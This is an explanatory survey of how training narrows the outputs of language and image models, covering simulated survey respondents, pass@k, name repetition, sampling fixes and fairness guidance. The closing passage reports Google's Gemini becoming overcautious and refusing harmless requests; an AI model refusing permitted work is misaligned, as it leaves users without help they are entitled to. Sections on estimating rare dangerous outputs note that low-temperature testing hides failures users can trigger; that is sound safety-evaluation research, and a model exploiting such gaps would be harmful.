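Even a model that follows the instruction may not answer as the group would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025) that models standing in for people both flatten and misportray groups. If a group answers 70/25/5 and the model gives the most common answer every time, it has flattened the group. If the model answers 25/70/5, it has kept the variety but misportrayed the group. The simulated subgroups that nearly all agreed about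 abortion are an example of flattening. Misportrayal is harder to detect because overall averages and diversity scores can both look right.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, built a measure for this. It has three parts, each with a maximum of 1:

- Accuracy is one minus the average distance between each group's real and simulated answers.
- Adaptability compares the typical size of the differences between groups in the model and in the survey.
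- Structure is the rank correlation between the real and simulated distances for every pair of groups, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose 2% of young people, 2% of middle-aged people and 11% of old people hold view C, but a model estimates these shares as 2%, 11% and 2%. If the groups are the same size, the model still gets C's overall share right, at 5%. It scores 0.94 on accuracy and 1 on adaptability, but 0 on structure, because it makes the middle-aged the outliers instead of the old.

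The researchers applied this to four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust, with up to 687 demographic groups. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, the median accuracy score was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. Some models' answers varied between groups at least as much as the survey's did, but rarely between the right groups. Random variation in the survey's smaller groups would lower the structure score even for a perfect model, so 0.06 may overstate the failure. Fine-tuning on Mexican survey answers moved the models closer to the average Mexican response but did not make them better at reproducing the differences among Mexicans.

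Models can also misportray people by making their tastes too broad. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all since superseded, to answer as each of 9,249 people from a 2012 US arts survey and say which of 17 kinds of music they liked. The simulated people liked more kinds than the real ones did, so the listeners at risk of disappearing are those with narrow tastes. The models also caricatured the links between taste and race or gender, and reproduced outdated links between taste and class.

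AI summaries can underrepresent minority views even when people have put them in writing. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested models on summarising 1,000 opinions at a time. The contributors had also said whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. Some gap is expected because a short summary has little room for a view that few people hold. The gap still matters in practice, because a rare objection may be the most useful comment a government agency receives, and at least seven US federal agencies were using AI tools to analyse public comments by 2024, according to *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025).

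### Setting the mix in advance

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse during preference tuning. The developer chooses a target q, which gives the share of answers that should express each perspective, and training adds a penalty for departing from it:

average reward − β D(π‖π_ref) − λ D(p‖q)

Here p is the model's actual distribution over perspectives, and λ is the weight of the new penalty. Without that penalty, the best policy is the π* derived earlier, with shares p* for the perspectives. The new term depends only on how often each perspective appears, so it gives no reason to change the answers within a perspective. The best policy therefore keeps π*'s choice among the answers for each view, and changes only the shares:

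p(s) ∝ p*(s)^(β/(β+λ)) · q(s)^(λ/(β+λ))

The table applies this to the 70/25/5 example at β = 1, with rewards that reflect the raters' preferences and 70/25/5 as the target.

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary RLHF) | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 81.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 72.6% | 23.4% | 4.0% |
| no limit | 70% | 25% | 5% |

The penalty also keeps a view from disappearing when β is small. Suppose every answer for A earns 1 point more than any answer for B or C. Under ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1, only about three answers in a million favor C. With λ = 1, C's share never falls below 2.3%, however small β becomes.

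Stance-distribution matching uses another language model as a judge to identify which prompts involve the chosen dimension and to place each answer on a seven-point scale between the dimension's two ends. Training then rewards stances that have recently been too rare and penalises those that have been too common.

Dierking and colleagues combined a reward model with a target distribution of views in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first, the reward favoured competitive achievement, and the target was an even split between accepting and questioning authority. The default probability of the achievement side rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the reward favoured indulgence over restraint, and the target concerned individualism. The divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions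 involved both dimensions and the two goals conflicted.

These runs show that a developer can raise a reward and steer the mix of views at the same time. They provide little evidence about small minorities, because both targets gave the two sides equal weight. The method also matches the target over all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet the target by taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Someone who asked only one of those questions would never see the other view. The judge that guided the training also scored the results. The researchers did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

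### Which mix of views is right?

Someone has to choose which distribution of stances a model should match, and the choice can't be derived from a formula. The main candidates are each view's share of the population, an even presentation of all reasonable views, and a single default that the user can override.

Mirroring the population suits simulated survey respondents better than it suits a personal assistant. If the assistant draws its opinion from the 70/25/5 distribution and users hold views in the same proportions, 55.5% of users receive an answer that matches their own view (the collision probability). Always answering A would match 70% of users, and choosing each of the three views equally often would match a third. Users who want to hear other views also gain little from random sampling, because each of them sees one answer with no sign of how opinion divides.

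Presenting the views together in one answer avoids leaving to chance which one a reader sees. Giving them equal space keeps minority views from being overlooked and avoids taking sides on questions of value. But it can make a fringe position look as well supported as a common one, and somebody still has to decide which views to include. An answer could describe each view fairly and also report how many people hold it, which would show how common each view is without excluding the less common ones. This suits questions about disputed policies but would be tedious for a recipe request.

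Dierking and colleagues lean towards a default that the user can override. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. This serves every user whose view the model knows, if the model is still steerable. But people can't ask for a view they have never heard of, and many will take the default as the model's considered judgement. The choice of default therefore still matters on political and moral questions, however steerable the model is.

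None of this applies to false views. If 5% of people believe that a vaccine causes a disease it does not cause, a model that mirrored the population would tell one user in 20 that it does, and presenting both views evenly would be worse. Post-training is meant to make such answers rare, along with advice that would get someone hurt. The difficulty is suppressing only those answers. In the CDEval experiments, training on some topics suppressed the same value on others, so training against a harmful view might also suppress legitimate views that resemble it. The experiments didn't test this, because every answer in the set was reasonable.

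A model also needs to recognise a harmful view in order to rebut it or to moderate a forum where people express it. In these experiments, recognition training restored the model's willingness to argue for the view along with its ability to identify it. A developer who wants a model to spot extremist propaganda but refuse to write it would need a more selective method.

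## Uncommon solutions and rare failures

An unusual proof and instructions for making a toxic gas may each appear once in 10,000 answers. Developers want to keep the proof and remove the instructions, but tests of typical answers can mislead them about both. Average scores can improve even if the model stops producing the proof, and the model may still be able to produce the instructions after they no longer appear in a test.

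### Pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a test set is the average over its problems.

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. A base model solves the easy ones 40% of the time and the hard ones 3% of the time. Reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%.

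| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 45% |
| 10 | 63% | 50% |
| 100 | 98% | 55% |

Training doubles the model's accuracy on a single try but greatly lowers its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 tries is correct. On the hard problems, the correct answer was already a minority mode, and training made it 30 times rarer. A high pass@100 is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests.

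### Do base models solve more problems?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained on checkable tasks led at k = 1, but their base models overtook them at larger k. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

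They concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it new ones. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that one base model solved, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning, so lucky guesses did not explain the base models' lead. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy helped only slightly, so the sampler was not the whole cause. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

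*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that an attempt should count only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

Other studies found problems that only the trained model solved. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved the harder mazes before training, in up to 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the harder mazes that had two turns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that use tools. On one category of tasks, the trained agent was slightly behind on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but 4 points ahead at 64 attempts. Usually the trained model is ahead on a single attempt and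 behind at many.

Many published crossovers are also weaker evidence than they look. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that scores at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. A test designed for this found a crossover in only one of nine public models at the usual limits on answer length, and that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

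The length limit matters because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of one base model's answers but only 12% of the trained model's. Yang therefore raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems.

| Trained model | Lead over its base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points |
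| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The crossovers in the two smaller models are statistically solid, so the effect is real, though small here. The larger models show no clear loss.

Yang also trained copies of one small base model and tested them on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. Four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems behind, although only one of these crossovers passed the strict test. A copy trained by SFT on worked solutions finished 24 problems ahead of the base model, even though SFT had reduced the average number of different final answers per problem from 18 to 9 in an earlier test of the same models. GRPO had reduced that average to about 4.

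### Overtraining and the choice of divergence

Part of the loss comes from training for too long. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

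They explain this by noting that training samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's success rate on that problem is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a solution. More training on the problem then can't raise pass@256 much, but it can still narrow the model's answers. The argument is weaker when the correct answer was a matter of luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% occasionally yields a correct answer in eight samples, yet its pass@256 is only 23%.

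When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where none of the eight sampled answers was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that such problems offer no successful reasoning to reinforce. But training can still make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which presumably explains the gain. Even after ordinary training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others, so the total fell despite these gains.

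Li and colleagues change the penalty for diverging from the reference policy, whereas MARA and IPS-GRPO change the reward. They sample eight answers to each training problem to identify the problems that the model already solves reliably. Training on those problems only penalises divergence from the starting model, while training on the rest follows the reward with no penalty. With forward KL, the penalty amounts to imitating correct answers that the starting model wrote. A second version uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically.

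Llama-3.1-8B was trained to write database queries, then tested on Bird (the benchmark it was trained for), Spider (a different set of databases) and mathematics. The last column averages six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
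| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

The new penalties improved greedy accuracy and recovered some of the coverage that GRPO lost, but pass@16 stayed below the untrained model's on both query benchmarks. On Bird, forward KL did no better than reverse KL at 16 attempts. It was better at preserving skills outside the training task, though rehearsing correct answers may have contributed as much to this as the direction of the divergence.

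Applying both the reward and the penalty to every problem raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the untrained model's score. But it lowered greedy accuracy to 57.4%, slightly below GRPO's.

### Models that solve open problems

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and every test problem has a known answer. In 2026, much stronger models trained with reinforcement learning solved long-open research problems in mathematics, so whatever this training removes, models can still find new solutions after it.

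This success is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account of how the training works, because a base model may be capable of every step in a proof and still almost never complete it. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99%, the model will complete the proof 13% of the time.

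The same training could still have left such a model unable to find other kinds of proof. To find out, researchers would have to give its base version the same problems, tools and number of attempts, then compare the kinds of proof each version finds.

### The same names in every story

Stories have no correct answers, but repeated details in them are easy to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. With ordinary prompts, a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most common names in all four languages. In French, Leo accounted for 16.6% of characters but only 0.7% of births in the civil registry.

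Two characters from the same model shared a name 7.3% of the time, about as often as if the model had picked from 14 equally common names. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced the repetition, but other names became overused, such as Hemlock for one Gemma model. In English, the ban also lowered the share of characters whose names appear in the registry from 52% to 20%. A method that drafts several sets of names and rejects overused ones cut the rate of shared names to 0.4%, and 44% of its English names were in the registry.

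The study did not compare base models with their post-trained versions, so it can't show which stage caused the concentration. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one recurring pattern, stories about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

### Failures too rare for a test

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 times. A test of 1,000 answers has a 1% chance of including one:

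1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 0.01

A model that fails once in 100,000 answers is expected to fail 1,000 times in 100 million answers to users. If a test of 1,000 answers finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but that could still mean up to 300,000 failures in 100 million answers.

Low temperature can hide much more common failures. If a failure depends on one token with a probability of 1 in 1,000, testing at T = 0.5 lowers that probability to about 1 in a million. If the product then runs at T = 1, users will see the failure about a thousand times as often as testers did. Even if the product also uses T = 0.5, anyone who can raise the temperature can bring the failure back.

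At T = 0, repeating a prompt gives the same answer, so it adds no information. Testing more prompts helps because the bad token may rank first on some of them. An average failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every prompt carries that small risk, or that one prompt in 100,000 fails every time.

### Estimating what a test did not show

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test to estimate how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment is to produce a given harmful output. It calculates this probability, p, for each test prompt, even if the output never appears in sampling. The method assumes that the riskiest prompt's −ln p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

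Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The logarithm of the failure probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will fail about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten riskiest test prompts.

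The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now old. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

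Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed text, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The largest extrapolation was a factor of 1,000, far short of the scale of a service that handles billions of requests. The method also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and attackers who adapt to the model will break that assumption.

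In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rarer events in much simpler models. They estimated how often a model would rank a chosen token first when given random strings from a known distribution. To establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they ran 4.3 billion inputs through each model. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

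Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, a failure on it counts as one thousandth of a failure. Another approach split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined them as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. It was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the failure.

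These experiments differed greatly from a safety test for a chatbot. The models had one to four layers, the failure was a single token at T = 0, and the input tokens were independent. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest events. The paper's new method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten events. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer screening for catastrophic failures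 might accept the resulting false alarms.

### When concentration reduces failures

Sharpening reduces failures when each bad output is less probable than the good ones. The table shows three cases where 30% of answers are wrong at T = 1, assuming each answer is a single token.

| Valid answers | Wrong answers | Failures at T = 0.5 | Failures at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 70% | Thirty at 1% each | 0.6% | 0% |
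| One at 70% | One at 30% | 16% | 0% |
| Seven at 10% each | One at 30% | 56% | 100% |

In the last case, valid answers outnumber errors by more than two to one, but one error is more common than any single valid answer. Sampling at low temperature makes that error dominant, and so does a majority vote that counts each different answer separately.

Reinforcement learning can lose rare correct answers even when the reward separates right answers from wrong ones, because a correct answer earns no reward if the small groups of training samples miss it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simple model with two modes to show how training can converge on the wrong one before sampling the right one.

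Yang found signs of this in the two smaller models that fell behind. Each had 33 problems, out of 1,060, that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. On these problems, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the trained model's attempts, and it was often the base model's most common error. The base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

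Removing the 33 problems eliminates the crossover, but at k = 128 this is true by definition, because they are the only problems the trained model lost. Further sampling is better evidence that the losses were not bad luck. In an earlier test, ProRL had failed 22 problems that its base model could solve, and 13 of them still had no correct answer after 4,352 attempts.

The training set for DeepScaleR, the other model, did not include these competition problems, so no reward corrected its answers to them. Training on problems where the most likely answer was usually right could have made the model produce that answer more consistently, even on problems where it was wrong. Such a failure is at least easy to detect if the test includes a prompt that triggers it, because a few samples will show it.

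## Recovering lost modes without retraining

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change what they ask for, and anyone who runs an open image generator can also change how it samples. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at sampling time alone cannot solve the loss of diversity. They did not test rewording the request, which can bring back answers that don't appear at any usable temperature.

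### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy for the mode collapse they attribute to typicality bias. It has three steps:

1. The prompt asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee.
2. The model writes all five jokes and their probabilities in one reply.
3. A program picks one joke at random, using either the stated probabilities or equal chances.

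A collapsed model asked for one joke nearly always returns its most probable joke, but even its most probable list of five jokes contains five different ones.

The researchers collected 30 outputs per prompt, five per call, from a range of commercial and open models and measured mean embedding distance as a percentage.

| Task | One answer per call | Plain list of five | List with probabilities |
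|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks the model for a list of answers with their probabilities, gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompts. Asking for a list without probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. Human raters found little difference between the two kinds of list for jokes (2.93 and 3.01 out of 4, against 1.83 for single answers), but for stories, only the list with probabilities helped.

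The paper also reports that verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with a released checkpoint for each training stage. The base model scored 22.5. After DPO, the model scored 5.3 with ordinary prompts and about 15 with verbalized sampling, which is two thirds of the base model's score. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the 17.2 points lost in training.

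A product that shows users one answer has to generate five, which takes longer and costs more. Quality scores for creative writing, typically in the 60s, also fell by 4.3 points for two smaller models and 2.7 for two larger ones. Having the model reason before writing the list avoided most or all of this loss. Longer lists gave more variety but lower quality.

Asking for probabilities in a verbalized sampling prompt may add little variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares prompts for questions with many valid answers. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 69% of the valid answers, and a similar prompt without probabilities covered 68%. A plain request for all the answers covered 90%.

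Stated probabilities are more useful than a plain list for showing how common each answer is. A complete list of US states gives every state a share of 2%. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's answers with an estimate of each state's share in web text. The KL divergence was 0.44 for the plain list and 0.14 with stated probabilities. In the 70/25/5 example, a plain list would include C but give no sign that it is rare.

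### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Models can describe some distributions much better than they can sample from them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran several simple tasks 200 times each on GPT-4o at temperature 1. When the prompt called for A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model answered A every time, and it switched entirely to B when they swapped the percentages. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

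Raising the temperature can't recover the lost modes on some tasks, where the top answer's logit was at least 14 above the next one. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of at least 14 / ln(70/30), or about 17, but the model's interface allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Eight ways of asking for one answer at a time produced average errors of 0.43 or more. Asking for the whole distribution in one reply cut the error to 0.03. The test was easy because the prompt had already stated the target.

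Opinion polls are a harder test because the model has to supply the share of each answer from what it has learned. On 100 questions from Pew surveys, pooling the answers of 100 simulated people gave an error of 0.46, while asking the model once for the population's distribution gave an error of 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for simulated people. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, discussed earlier, found the same advantage for describing the distribution on two other surveys.

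Post-training seems to widen this gap. On five sampling tasks, the average error rose from about 0.2 in the base versions of three small open models to between 0.34 and 0.54 in their instruction-tuned versions. Each base model still failed two of the five tasks.

For simulations that need a separate answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the person's description. This cut the polling error from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra computation. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps separating Democrats from Republicans also rose, from 0.57 to 0.68. This suggests that the improvement did not come only from spreading answers more evenly, which the census experiment showed shuffling can do.

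### Can stated distributions be trusted?

A model's stated distribution can be stable for the most likely answers but unreliable for rare ones. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely travellers with given profiles were to choose each of 300 US airports. They repeated each request up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2.

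The most likely destinations settled quickly, but more replies added others. For trips from Indianapolis, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters listed 19 destinations in one reply and 32 across 20 replies. The 8-billion-parameter version went from 29 to 100. One reply could easily leave out a minority mode, so the mode's absence from a single reply is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

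Different models also gave very different distributions, so they can't all be right. Llama models of different sizes had the same top five destinations in fewer than 13% of cases, and changing the model altered the answers more than changing the prompt did. Huang and colleagues did not compare the answers with real travel data, so we can't tell from the study which model is most accurate.

These results show that some of the diversity lost in training can be recovered at inference, at least for short answers. The knowledge is often still in the weights, and asking the model for a list can elicit it when repeated sampling does not. Recovery is less complete for long texts, as the Tulu result shows, and no model can list every possible proof or novel with its probability.

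### Scoring an atypical picture

An image generator can't write out a list of pictures with probabilities, so researchers change the sampling process instead. Minority-seeking samplers push each picture towards something less typical. One such method, which Um and Ye published in 2024, uses the generator's own denoising as a test of typicality:

1. Partway through sampling, the generator estimates the finished picture, x̂.
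2. The sampler adds fresh noise to that estimate.
3. The generator denoises the result in one step.
4. The sampler measures how far the picture moved, then adjusts the noisy picture to increase that distance.

If D is the denoiser, σ the amount of noise and ε random noise, the score is

atypicality = distance between x̂ and D(x̂ + σε)

Denoising pulls a picture towards those to which the generator assigns high probability. Suppose 95% of pictures lie at +1 on a line and 5% at −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. On average, a picture at +1 moves by only 0.07, while one at −1 moves by 1.28 because the denoiser usually treats it as a noisy version of the common kind.

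d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, point out a weakness of measuring the distance in pixels. The score then responds to pose, background and lighting more than to what the picture shows.

### Rare for the model or rare in the world

A picture can be rare for a generator merely because of how its developers chose the training images. Park and Um (2026) give the example of a dog on a white background in *Beyond Generative Priors*. Their method, JEPA guidance, measures rarity with a separate network, usually DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million varied images. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a family of networks that learn by predicting one part of an image's representation from another.

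Earlier research found that JEPA networks implicitly encode how common an image is. Their representations respond more strongly to small changes in images from well-covered regions of the training data. JEPA guidance estimates this response during sampling and steers towards images where it is weak. The guidance starts after the first fifth of the steps because earlier image estimates are too blurry to judge.

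The two definitions picked out different images on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The images that were unusual within the dataset came from many classes. Of the 25 rarest according to DINOv2, 60% were birds and 24% were planes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft.

The next table compares generated pictures with the real images that DINOv2 scores as most atypical, so recall here means coverage of unusual images.

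| Sampler | Precision, faces | Recall, faces | Precision, ImageNet | Recall, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Re-noising score | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| JEPA guidance | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

On faces, the re-noising method covered more of the unusual images, but far more of the images it generated fell outside the realistic range. JEPA guidance kept most of the precision on both datasets. But the comparison favours JEPA guidance, because the same kind of score selected the reference images and guided the sampler.

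In a practical test that avoids that problem, Park and Um trained classifiers to recognise 40 facial attributes. Adding 30,000 faces made with JEPA guidance to the training data raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.746 to 0.775. Adding 50,000 faces from the re-noising method raised it to 0.757.

In JEPA guidance, "rare in the world" means rare in DINOv2's training images. People who are common in daily life but seldom photographed would therefore count as rare.

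### Varied starting noise

The random noise that a diffusion sampler starts from strongly influences the picture. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, select starting noise from which the prompt pulls less strongly towards one dominant picture. Their method, DivIn, makes two one-step estimates of the finished picture, one with the prompt and one without. The distance between them, U, measures the strength of the pull. DivIn then favours starting noise x in proportion to

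exp(−τU) × (usual probability of x)

where τ controls how strongly it avoids a large U. In practice, it takes one small step towards lower U, pulls the noise back towards its usual range and adds a little fresh randomness. Without the fresh randomness, different starting points become more alike and much of the gain disappears.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten pictures for each ImageNet class, recall rose from 0.50 to 0.57 and the Vendi score from 4.27 to 4.69. Precision fell by less than 0.01, and generation took about 3% longer. A higher τ raised recall to 0.61 but reduced precision by about 0.03.

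DivIn helped less on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it raised the Vendi score for four pictures per prompt from 1.80 to 1.86. Interval guidance, a guidance schedule discussed earlier, reached 1.96 alone and 1.97 with DivIn. Anyone already using a good guidance schedule on that model would therefore gain little from adding DivIn.

### Diversity across a batch

Another approach chooses several starting points together so that the finished pictures differ. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, estimate every picture in a batch from its starting noise and build a table S of similarities between them. Their method, DetNO, adjusts the noise to minimise

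−log det S + λ × (sum of squared changes to the estimates)

The determinant det S measures how much the batch varies as a whole, and is zero if any two pictures are identical. If three pictures all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, the similarities sum to 1.5 and the determinant is 0.5. If two pictures are identical and each has a similarity of 0.25 to the third, the sum is still 1.5 but the determinant is zero, so a method that only adds up similarities would miss the duplicate.

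The λ term keeps each estimate near its original. Without it, some pictures turned into cartoons or had corrupted colours.

In a test on artificial data, eight common modes held 80% of the probability and eight rare ones held 20%. Guidance lost all the rare modes. An earlier method that pushes pairs of samples apart recovered them but distorted the common ones. DetNO covered all 16, although the researchers did not report whether it preserved the 80/20 split.

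On Stable Diffusion 3, the Vendi score for five pictures rose from 4.25 to 4.40, while ImageReward fell slightly, from 1.05 to 1.01. The determinant may matter little in such small batches, because on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DetNO scored 4.802 and a version that added up the similarities instead scored 4.801. Lee and colleagues found that DetNO's lead over the earlier pairwise method grew with larger batches, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

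DetNO does nothing for someone who asks for one picture, because there is no other picture for it to differ from.

### Steering towards named groups

A more varied batch of images may still contain only men. Fairness guidance lets the user name an attribute and set the share of each group. Most earlier methods need labelled images or a classifier for each attribute, but d'Audiffret and colleagues' method, Debias Anything, needs only short descriptions, such as "a photo of an old person".

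An image–text encoder, which places matching pictures and sentences close together, turns each description into a direction. The encoder works poorly on half-finished pictures, so the researchers train a small network, once for each generator, to predict how the encoder would represent the finished picture. For a batch of ten with an even target for gender, the sampler assigns five pictures to each group at each step, matching each picture to the group it already resembles as far as the quotas allow. It then steers each picture towards its assigned group.

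Steering towards groups can reduce variety in other attributes. In one set of generated faces, every person was centred and looking at the camera. Adding a second term, based on the re-noising score but measured in the encoder's representation, restored some variety in pose and age.

On job prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the distance from an even split fell as follows.

| | Gender | Age | Race |
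|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Debias Anything | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| DiffLens, which uses labelled images | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

If this is the usual straight-line distance between the two sets of shares, 0.56 for gender corresponds to a split of about 90/10 and 0.20 to about 64/36. Debias Anything therefore removes much of the imbalance but not all. It was more consistent across the three attributes than DiffLens, and image quality, measured by FID, improved slightly.

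d'Audiffret and colleagues warn that a control that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero. Their method doesn't determine which share is fair, and steering one attribute can shift another. On a set of celebrity faces, for example, changing the share of people with glasses also changed the gender balance.

### Overcorrection

An even split that suits the prompt "a doctor" can be absurd for another. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got some that showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Pictures of America's founding fathers had similar errors. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

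Google said that it had tuned the system to show a range of people, but had not accounted for prompts where doing so was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

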